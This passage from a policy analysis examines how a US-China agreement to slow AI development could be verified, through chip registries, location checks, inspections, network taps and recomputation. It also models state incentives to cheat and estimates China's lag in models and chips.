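The two ideas do not always go together. In January, Trump was easing the ban on selling advanced chips to China, while Amodei, who wants companies to slow down, called the sales "crazy", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Recent US policy is therefore a poor test of what a strict embargo could achieve.

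The length of the lead creates a dilemma for both. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot". *America First*, by mtslive, raises the possibility that, with such a lead, the country could slow its own companies for a while without being overtaken. If the lead is only six to nine months, slowing down alone is risky, but the benefit of staying ahead is also unclear. A Lawfare commentary argues that the AI race has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy the leader's discoveries, so racing can help those rivals advance faster.

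The best argument for racing ahead instead of making a staged agreement is that a small lead could become a large one. If AI takes over AI research, a country that reaches that point a few months early might pull away before its rival can copy the results. But this is also when supporters of pacing most fear losing control of AI. Racing works only if the leader can get through that period at full speed without a disaster. Trump assumes this is possible when he claims that winning would help address the risks.

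### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Researchers could test whether AI training can go undetected by hiding a training run among ordinary cloud workloads and asking inspectors to find it. They could also compare chip production records with the chips that auditors locate to learn how well a treaty or an embargo could work. The yearly output and performance of Chinese-made chips would show whether Western control of the chip supply will fade in five years or ten.

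Analysts could also investigate the reasons for China's progress by estimating how much Kimi K3 owed to copied American models, smuggled chips or original research, and comparing that with any delay caused by US rules. They could check whether Beijing is racing for superintelligence at all, since Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests that the usual American account may misread China's priorities. Hammond's forecast can soon be tested. He calculated that recent trends implied roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027, although he suspected that companies would keep most of them private.

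China's reliability is harder to measure in advance. A modest agreement, such as one on reporting AI incidents, would provide some evidence of how both governments behave, but it would not persuade critics who expect Beijing to keep minor commitments and break important ones.

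## How long each kind of monitoring takes to build

Choussat and Khoja believe that inspectors could check a slowdown with existing methods, while the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" believe that the tools do not exist. Both can be partly right, because monitoring includes many methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts them by what they require of the monitored country: little or no access, permission to enter, or rules about its hardware. A government can demand a chip maker's sales records within days. Hardware that proves to a hostile government what a chip has computed, without revealing anything else, may need years of research. The methods that are ready soonest tend to either reveal little about how companies use their chips or expose many secrets.

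### Sales records and chip registries

A registry starts with factories reporting the serial numbers of the AI chips they make, and sellers reporting who bought them. Owners then report where each chip is, and tell the regulator when they move, sell or scrap it. If a factory made a chip and no owner reports it, the regulator counts it as missing.

A chip registry shows how much computing power a company or country should have, but not how they use it. It works for chips of any age or design. An American registry would miss chips from Chinese factories unless the Chinese government shared their production records. Owners may also lie. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the United States and China already require some self-reporting from AI developers, but that this does not replace outside checks.

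Companies already hold much of the information needed for monitoring. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia requires neoclouds, which rent out AI chips, to name their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates any chips to them. Governments can also act quickly. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that overseas data centers would need a license to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. The rule took effect three days later, and data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to comply.

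US rules score a chip by multiplying its rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At full rated speed, that many chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in about 15 days. The new rule is therefore too loose to enforce that ceiling, though it is strict for an export control.

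A registry of new chips could start within months and would take mainly clerical work. Finding older chips would take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists tracking existing chips among the jobs governments need to start early.

### Satellites and electricity use

States can look for undeclared data centers without anyone's permission, using national technical means such as satellites and signals collection. Analysts search images for large buildings with heavy cooling equipment and new power lines, compare them with electricity records where they can get them, and check the results against the list of declared sites. The satellites already exist, so the extra work mostly requires analysts' time.

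The method works well for very large sites. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps twice that with cooling and other equipment. A site with 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, which is hard to disguise. A site with 1,000 would need about 1.4 megawatts, roughly the average demand of a thousand American homes, and many ordinary factories use more.

Even a perfect search would reveal little about what happens inside the facilities it finds. Harack and colleagues think states can use such methods to learn roughly how a rival is investing in computing and power, but not the details of its computations. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

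Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centers. One reason is distributed training, in which several data centers work on the same model over long-distance connections. As this improves, a state could spread a prohibited run across many sites that each look unremarkable. An agreement would give violators a strong reason to do this, so today's large, visible data centers are a poor guide to what inspectors would have to find.

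### Inspectors on site

An inspection can begin as soon as a government grants access. Inspectors visit a declared data center, count its chips, compare the serial numbers with the registry and install cameras to detect any removal of chips. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If checking each server takes a minute, ten inspectors would need about 21 hours each, so they could finish within three working days.

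Inspectors can confirm from the visit how many chips are at the site, whatever their design, but not what the chips are running. Whole-lab inspection would provide much of that information, but only if governments let foreign inspectors read companies' internal records.

Surprise is also important. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, criticizes a US bill for allowing "periodic" audits, because owners who know the schedule can prepare. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

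Employees are another source of information that needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues propose confidential whistleblower programs and staff interviews by inspectors. Both methods have precedents and need relatively little preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They may become less useful as AI agents take over more research, since projects with fewer employees have fewer potential whistleblowers.

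With physical access, engineers could also restrict what a data center can do. Training a model on thousands of chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in each group would have fast connections to one another, but their connection to the outside would be very slow, enough to send text but not to train a model jointly with other groups. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing the code. Engineers could probably build this setup with minor changes to existing technology.

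Whether such a restriction is strong enough depends on the limit. A group of 128 H100s at full rated speed would take about 25 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so slow connections would work well against runs of that size. But the same group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in about three months. Negotiators who chose the lower limit would need much smaller groups or another check. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken the restriction further.

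### Location checks on chips

A chip could also report its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light,

distance to the chip ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches a server after two milliseconds is within about 200 kilometers of that server. Using several servers can narrow down the location. A slow network may make the chip appear farther away than it is, but never nearer.

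The check confirms roughly where a chip is without anyone visiting it or reading what it computes. It fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, since another machine could then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem and expect chips to need better protection against tampering.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that non-US neoclouds would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) says the tool is free. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia has given neither a start date for the requirement nor the total number of chips needed to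 calculate the share covered.

The same article cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. They cannot reliably distinguish neighboring data centers, and they cannot show that a customer in another country is renting the chip. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed self-reports, which Nvidia says work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That excludes the H100 and H200, including the H100s already smuggled into China.

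Location checks are close to ready for new chips whose owners cooperate. They are less ready for a treaty, because a system that reports to American auditors about chips outside the United States would give China no information about chips in Virginia or Texas. China would need its own way to check those chips, and both sides would need to trust the servers and keys.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips to China. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators would add it to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to the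 addition on December 3. As of December 5, the act is not yet law.

Supporters have long said the technology exists. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. A few weeks later, it decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which suggests Foster is right about basic location checks, though not necessarily about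 checks that could withstand a determined government.

Opponents also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that adding location features could weaken the systems that depend on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the software would use features the chips already have and could not read what the chips compute. This reply is fairly convincing for a check that only measures location. It would be weaker for Foster's original idea, which would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up, because anyone who gained control of that function could disable a data center.

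The bill might not produce much new technology anyway. A version from August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism for verifying its location before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, also accepts periodic audits of the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have a year to impose the requirement, using techniques feasible on the day the act becomes law. If Congress passes similar wording this month, the deadline will fall in December 2027. The department could meet it with paperwork and visits, which would give chip makers little reason to develop anything stronger.

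### Devices that record data-center traffic

Network taps are one way to find out what chips are doing, which counting and locating them does not show. Experts from both countries would first vet the design. Technicians would then attach the taps to a data center's cables, and the operator would declare what the chips were running. A secure computer would later compare the recorded traffic with the declaration and report to inspectors only whether the two matched.

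Taps could confirm that a group of chips ran a declared job and nothing else, for example that the chips answered users' questions and did not train a model. Taps would not detect chips at undeclared sites or work that never crosses the tapped cables.

Baker and colleagues think some taps could fit existing chips, while the strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chip. The devices may be easier to build than the analysis. The researchers say that using the traffic to prove a cluster ran only the declared job is an open problem. Until engineers solve it, taps could help catch careless cheating but might not reassure a government that expects careful cheating. Scott Alexander's estimate of one to two years for Plan A's monitoring technology is therefore optimistic, unless governments are willing to start with devices that a rival might be able to fool.

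Power meters and other sensors are a simpler alternative. They can show whether a data center is busier than its operator admits. Scher and Thiergart expect it would be difficult to identify the kind of work from power use alone if a well-resourced state were trying to hide it. Identifying the work might be feasible if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn the typical power use of honest jobs.

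### Recomputing a sample of the work

In recomputation, inspectors rerun a sample of a declared job to see whether they get the same result:

1. The developer saves snapshots of a model as it trains, along with the code and data, and deposits a digital fingerprint of these records so that nobody can change them later.
2. Inspectors choose some of the segments between snapshots at random.
3. A data center that both sides trust reruns those segments and compares the results with the developer's snapshots.
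4. Inspectors add up the computing time that the confirmed jobs required and subtract it from the total that the chips could have supplied.

A small sample can be surprisingly effective. If a developer has faked a share *f* of the segments, and inspectors recompute *n* of them and recognize every fake they rerun, then

chance of catching at least one fake = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are faked, inspectors who check 300 have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1% are faked, that chance falls to 26%, and they would need to check about 3,000 to reach 95%.

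The subtraction in the last step is harder, because it has to account for nearly all the computing time. If inspectors cannot explain 1% of what 10,000 H100s could do in 90 days at full rated speed, the gap is about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or three-quarters of the draft treaty's ceiling. The same gap would be unimportant under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Chips never run at their full rated speed, so inspectors must also predict how fast an honestly reported job should run, which Baker and colleagues list as another open problem. If that prediction is off by several percent, inspectors could not enforce the lower ceiling with this method alone.

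Recomputation works with existing chips, but it needs a data center that neither government could use to steal the other's models or fake the results, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Making the data center trustworthy to both governments would cost more than the chips. Rerunning 1% of the work of a 100,000-chip data center would take about 1,000 similar chips, which would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price of $500,000 for sixteen H100s. The building, its guards and vetting every component would add to this.

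Two runs of the same job can also differ slightly even when the developer is honest, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors have to decide how large a difference is suspicious without accusing honest developers or leaving room for cheating.

### Two pilots, and no results yet

Engineers began testing some of these methods in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that combines network taps with recomputation. The pilot uses DiFR, a technique that measures how far a model's recorded outputs are from those a trusted copy would produce, allowing for small rounding differences. Amodo is also working on ways to fingerprint network traffic, analyze power use, and prove that a chip's memory has been wiped.

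Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the protections, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a better test than a demonstration by the developer because the red team has no reason to make the equipment look good.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes both projects but reports no results from either. It lists the kinds of claims that such systems might confirm, for example that chips are running only finished models, or that a company is using a particular model that has passed certain tests. Amodo also asks governments and AI developers which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one.

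A good result on one or two racks would be a long way from a working treaty. Large training runs use thousands of chips, break down often, and change as engineers adjust them. An error that happens once a month on a rack of 72 chips would happen more than 40 times a day on 100,000 chips. Inspectors would need to distinguish those errors from attempts to cheat.

### Tamper-resistant hardware

The most ambitious method is a hardware-enabled mechanism that checks or restricts a chip's work from within a protected case. One design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), attaches a secure processor to an AI chip. The processor saves snapshots of the chip's memory, compares them with the declared job, and can control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. The case would destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

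Such devices could check compliance with detailed rules without showing inspectors the model or the data. They would only work on chips fitted with them, so governments would still need a registry to find the rest. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They give no estimate for manufacturing and installing millions of devices, which would probably take considerably longer.

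Building the protection into the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, according to Baker and colleagues. Some chips already have related features, such as secure boot, which lets them run only approved software, and confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's owner. But a rival government would have to trust the chip's designer and the factory that made it. Engineers would need to develop openly vetted designs, persuade chip makers to adopt them, and find a way to check that finished chips match the designs. Owners might then have to replace insecure chips.

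New chips could replace old ones fairly quickly in a growing industry. If the world's installed computing power doubled every year, chips sold before the new design would make up only a quarter of the total after two years. An agreement that restricted chip production would slow replacement and leave inspectors dependent on older hardware for longer. Devices that fit existing chips are therefore especially valuable to supporters of the strictest agreements, which would benefit least from new chips.

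### Why the published estimates differ

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-center computations today but could after five years of serious effort, although they also write that a few years of intense work might be enough. Scher and Thiergart write that inspections could begin at once and one device could be ready in under two years, but that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research. Baker and colleagues write that readiness depends on progress on a list of technical problems, and they expect that it will be possible to circumvent devices until that progress is made. In the most recent of the four papers, Shih and colleagues distinguish between verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and conclude that the methods vary in maturity.

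Much of the difference comes from what each group assumes governments will let inspectors see. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will and argue that more physical access can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. That assumption rules out many of the shortcuts that make early verification possible.

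The groups also consider different violations. Baker and colleagues look for uses of thousands of chips over several months. Harack and colleagues assume that states can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly, so inspectors would also have to watch small sites. A device that works in a laboratory is also at a much earlier stage than a system that covers most of the world's chips, so an estimate of "under two years" for the device is compatible with "five years" for the system.

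The groups' broad agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because their membership overlaps. Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage both co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues. Scher also co-wrote the mechanisms report, and Brundage co-wrote the one by Baker and colleagues. None of the groups had a completed large-scale test to learn from.

All these periods start when serious work begins, not when the researchers published their estimates. Five years from July 2025 would be mid-2030, but in July 2026 employees of the leading companies were still asking the US government to support the work. Since then, AI systems have become much better at engineering, which could shorten the research on software, such as the analysis of network traffic. They would do less to speed up factories, installation or negotiations over whose equipment to trust. They could also help a government find flaws in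 the devices.

### What inspectors could check, and when

The estimates and the calculations above suggest a rough schedule, counted from the day that governments commit money and agree to let inspectors in.

| Time | Limits that inspectors could probably check | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | A cap on the number of chips at large declared sites; a ban on enlarging them; a shutdown of whole sites | What running chips are doing, unless governments accept whole-lab inspection; small hidden sites |
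| Two years | A rule that declared sites only run finished models, using slow connections between groups of chips; a cap of around 10²⁶ FLOP at a few cooperative sites, using recomputation | Distributed training at small sites; secrets that inspectors would still see |
| Five years | Caps on training compute, and rules on which models may run, at most declared data centers, with much better protection for secrets | Chips missing from the registry; better algorithms; AI in weapons and other mobile devices |

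A ceiling as low as 10²⁴ FLOP is hard to fit into this schedule. Inspectors could enforce it early by switching off every chip they could not account for, as the draft treaty proposes. They would need very precise accounting and very few missing chips to enforce it while companies kept using their chips normally, and five years may not be enough to achieve both. Negotiators who want a limit soon could begin by shutting down some sites or capping the number of chips, both of which inspectors can see.

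*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly advises governments to build an incomplete system first, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once they have the will. A registry and regular visits would provide a place to install better devices later. This advice supports starting monitoring early, but it does not require governments to delay every limit until the monitoring is finished.

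Several tests could change the schedule. In the most informative one, Lucid's red team would try to hide a training run from the taps and meters. If the team failed repeatedly, and another team failed on a cluster of several thousand chips, governments might have a usable system in about two years. If Lucid's team succeeded cheaply against every design, governments would have to rely on inspectors for most of the five years or longer.

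Amodo's pilot could show how often recomputation produces false alarms about honest operators. A low rate on one rack would justify a trial at a working data center, and the number of false alarms there would show how many inspectors a treaty needs. A trial registry could test the easiest method by comparing one year's chip production with the chips that auditors find. If 5% were missing, a low training ceiling would be unenforceable regardless of what devices engineers built, while a gap of 0.1% would make even strict limits much more plausible.

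Research on distributed training could lengthen the schedule. If developers showed they could train a leading model over ordinary internet connections with little loss of speed, slow connections between groups of chips would no longer keep a site from training. Inspectors would then have to watch many more small sites. Even after two years, checking that a site ran only finished models would depend on recomputation and taps that nobody has yet tested at scale.

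## Who gains while monitoring exists but limits do not

If reliable monitoring takes two to five years to build, companies could train several more generations of models before any limit applies. Whether this period protects states or rewards those who delay depends largely on whether the ability to detect cheating grows faster than the incentive to cheat.

### A simple model of cheating

The numbers in this model are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose two states have agreed on a limit and one of them is considering a secret training run. If nobody detects the run, the state gains *G*. If inspectors detect it, the state loses *C*, through sanctions, lost access to chips or the rival's return to racing. When the chance of detection is *p*, the state can expect to gain (1 − *p*)*G* − *pC*. Cheating does not pay if

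*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *C*)

This example keeps *C* at 3 and doubles *G* each year, because a secret lead becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. The table compares the required chance of detection with the chance two monitoring programs would achieve if they improved steadily.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from undetected cheating (*G*) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
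| Required chance of detection | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| Fast program's chance of detection | 10% | 45% | 80% |
| Slow program's chance of detection | 30% | 40% | 50% |

Waiting helps with the fast program, because a limit would fail at the start but inspectors would have a comfortable margin after two years. The slow program makes waiting harmful. A limit could hold for about the first year, but by the end of the second, cheating would be worthwhile even though monitoring had improved throughout.

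Even the fast program does not justify waiting the full two years. It passes the required level after about nine months, so waiting longer delays a limit that would already work.

The result depends on the ratio of *G* to *C*. If the penalty quadrupled along with the gain, the required chance would stay at 25%, and both programs would be good enough after two years. Governments could therefore shorten the interim by agreeing on harsher penalties or by building better devices. A limit might also slow the growth of *G* by holding back the models that make cheating valuable. That is a reason to start early, and the table does not account for it.

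### Detection has to come in time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, reaches the same rule with a more detailed model of a leader and a follower that both pause. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected and 1.0 if they race. A country therefore gains 0.7 by cheating undetected and loses 1.5 if caught, so inspectors need a 32% chance of detecting cheating to deter it. These payoffs are also illustrative.

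At that level of monitoring, a rational government would not cheat, but one that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is over three times what either country would pay for in the model. A government that cannot tolerate even one successful breach therefore needs much better monitoring than the simple rule suggests.

Gan also accounts for how long the other side has to respond. In the example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a paused leader in secret. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. A project started one year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, and one started after two years would need 5.7. The countries would have to pay for more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months the agreement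 would no longer be worth the cost.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start at all. That is a good reason to develop cheaper tools first. However, if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement's duration would fall from 19 months to 11. Chips that accumulate during the interim could therefore undo some of the benefit of cheaper monitoring. Governments could limit this with an early cap on the number of chips at large declared sites.

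The threat of punishment must also be believable. If racing is extremely dangerous, a leader that catches its rival cheating may prefer to stay paused. When Gan assumes an 80% chance that a race causes catastrophe, the threat to resume racing becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from about month 6 to month 10. Waiting without doing that research would not make the threat believable.

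### The clusters to watch keep shrinking

If algorithms improve threefold each year, then after two years a secret project needs only a ninth as many chips to reach the same capability in the same time. The fast program's 80% chance of detection is useful only if it applies to this smaller cluster.

Recent estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, and about ninefold among the most capable models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table starts with a job that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents.

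| Yearly fall in required compute | H100-equivalents needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Threefold | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| Sixfold | 1,700 | 280 |
| Ninefold | 1,100 | 120 |
| Sixtyfold | 170 | 3 |

The starting size is also roughly the smallest hidden site that analysts have good reason to think they can find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that this figure rests on a single analysis, and that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough. If progress is threefold a year, then after a two-year interim inspectors would have to find sites with about a ninth as many chips to be as effective as they were at the start. At ninefold progress, satellites would be almost useless for finding such sites, and governments would depend on chip records and informants.

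The rate of algorithmic progress might fall once a limit applied. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more at larger scales. If that pattern holds, a cap on training would slow algorithmic progress, while an interim without a cap would let it continue. A small secret project would also benefit less than the headline rates imply. This makes the highest rows of the table less alarming, but it strengthens the case for an early cap.

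Some changes during an interim could make later limits much harder to enforce, however good the monitoring became. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. If a company trained a model that could automate AI research, inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters to stop people from using it. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival, because nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain.

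Barnett rates algorithmic progress and the creation of such models as almost impossible to reverse, but rates successfully fooling monitoring devices as reversible. By that reasoning, governments should worry more about what companies build in the interim than about flaws in the first inspection system. Nevertheless, Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not call for an immediate halt in this paper. The paper mostly recommends preparatory steps, such as tracking chips, requiring companies to report capabilities and steering small buyers toward rented computing power.

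### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well overall as an OpenAI model from six months earlier. The research group Epoch AI calculates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

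The gap may have narrowed in the first half of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that Kimi K3, released in July, was at least four months behind and most likely six, but added that more progress now happens each month.

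A few observers think China has already caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute took this view after Kimi K3 appeared, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3% in October. Chinese models could still be several months behind with a gap that small, because scores bunch together when most models do well on a test. The direction seemed less clear by late November, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

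These comparisons cover released models. Froman (2026) notes in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that leading US companies are holding back their most advanced models, so the true American lead may be longer.

Chris McGuire, whom Froman interviewed, argues that a lead of six to eight months makes restraint politically difficult for Washington and encourages Beijing to cut corners on safety. McGuire wants the United States to widen its lead first so that it has room to regulate. Gan's model partly supports this. In the model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

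But a wider lead can make the follower more eager to cheat. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control at stake in a race instead of 50%, Gan's agreement would last about 11 months instead of 19. The follower would gain less from complying, so it would risk less by cheating. A leader that uses the interim to pull ahead may gain time to respond to cheating while giving the follower more reason to try it.

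### How many chips China has

The American lead is much larger in chips than in models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, while Nvidia's output for the year equals about 23 million. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

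China has more computing power than its factories alone could supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the sources in April 2026:

| Source | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
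| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The smuggling estimate combines 140,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025. The 2025 figure was 240,000 until news of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. That single case raised the figure by 30%, which suggests that nobody knows how many chips are hidden. The range for smuggled chips spans more than a million H100-equivalents.

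At half their rated speed, the 452,000 H100s in the middle estimate could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days if they were all in one place. A secret project would get less out of them, because the chips are probably scattered and, as ChinaTalk notes, Nvidia would not repair a smuggled cluster. Even so, there are too many chips for negotiators to ignore.

Remote access makes counting harder. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use distant data centers for large training runs, but according to McGuire, the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, a registry would have to record who uses each chip as well as where it is.

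While monitoring exists without limits, American companies will probably add computing power much faster than Chinese ones, and Chinese companies will probably stay several months behind in model capability by using foreign chips and copying American models. Which country gains overall depends on what counts toward the eventual limit.

### Which rules would favor each side

A common cap on the size of training runs would favor China. The largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If both countries were capped at that level, American companies would have to stop scaling up their runs, while Chinese companies could keep going until they reached it. Capping each country at its own current level would preserve the American lead, so China would have less reason to sign.

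A common cap on the total number of chips would have a different effect. ChinaTalk puts the world's AI chips at about 20 million H100-equivalents. If American companies can use nearly all the chips that China cannot use, they have access to about 17 million, six times as many as China. China would need about 16 years to reach a common cap of 17 million if it added only Huawei's chips at the 2026 rate of production. Such a cap might be easier to negotiate than a common cap on training, because China would get formally equal treatment and the United States would keep a large advantage for years. It would do little for safety by itself, since 17 million chips running at half speed could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in just over three hours.

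The date negotiators use to measure current levels also matters. If each country's cap depended on its holdings when the limit began, both would have a reason to buy as many chips as possible in the interim. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips anyway. Another year at 2026 production rates could increase the American advantage from six to one to as much as eleven to one, if China got none of Nvidia's output. China would therefore prefer an early date and the United States a late one. Basing caps on holdings on the day monitoring starts, or earlier, would remove the reward for buying more chips before the limit.

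Registering only new chips would similarly favor the country with more hidden old ones, probably China, until those chips wore out. At Nvidia's current rate of production, such a registry could cover more than half of the world's AI computing power within about a year. It would leave out about 17 million chips available to American companies, but most of these are in large data centers that are hard to hide. It would also leave out China's smuggled chips, which have no reliable records. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by covering existing chips too.

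Limits that begin while monitoring is weak would most constrain the country whose data centers are easier to see. Suppose *G* is 2 and *C* is 3, so inspectors need a 40% chance of detecting a violation to deter cheating. If they have a 60% chance of catching an American violation but only a 30% chance of catching a Chinese one, the limit would bind the United States while China could profit from cheating. American chips are probably easier to count. However, American cloud companies refused to tell ChinaTalk how much of their computing power serves Chinese customers, and either country could keep chips at military sites.

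One remedy would be to count missing chips against a country's cap. For example, negotiators could assume that China holds the high estimate of 1.3 million smuggled H100-equivalents, and reduce that number as China registers chips or shows that the estimate is wrong. China would then have a reason to disclose more. A neutral body would need to make the estimates, since each government could gain by exaggerating what its rival was hiding.

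### Would an American limit slow China too?

The AI Futures Project's claim that an American limit would also slow Chinese firms depends on how much those firms copy from American ones. The group estimates the raw American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, twice as long as Scher and colleagues expect.

Gan's model shows how copying could account for the difference. Each month the follower makes some progress through its own research and closes a fixed share of the remaining gap by copying. When the leader stops, copying still helps at first, but the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. If the two countries had been advancing at the same speed, and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, then

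catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

where *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. A six-month lead lasts 12 months if *u* is about 3.9, which means that copying provides about 80% of the follower's progress. With no copying, the lead lasts only the original six months.

A fuller version, in which research speeds up over time, gives similar results. The lead lasts 12 months if copying provides 81% of Chinese progress, 9.1 months if it provides 61% and 7.6 months if it provides 41%. Gan derived the 81% from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so that figure is not independent evidence for them.

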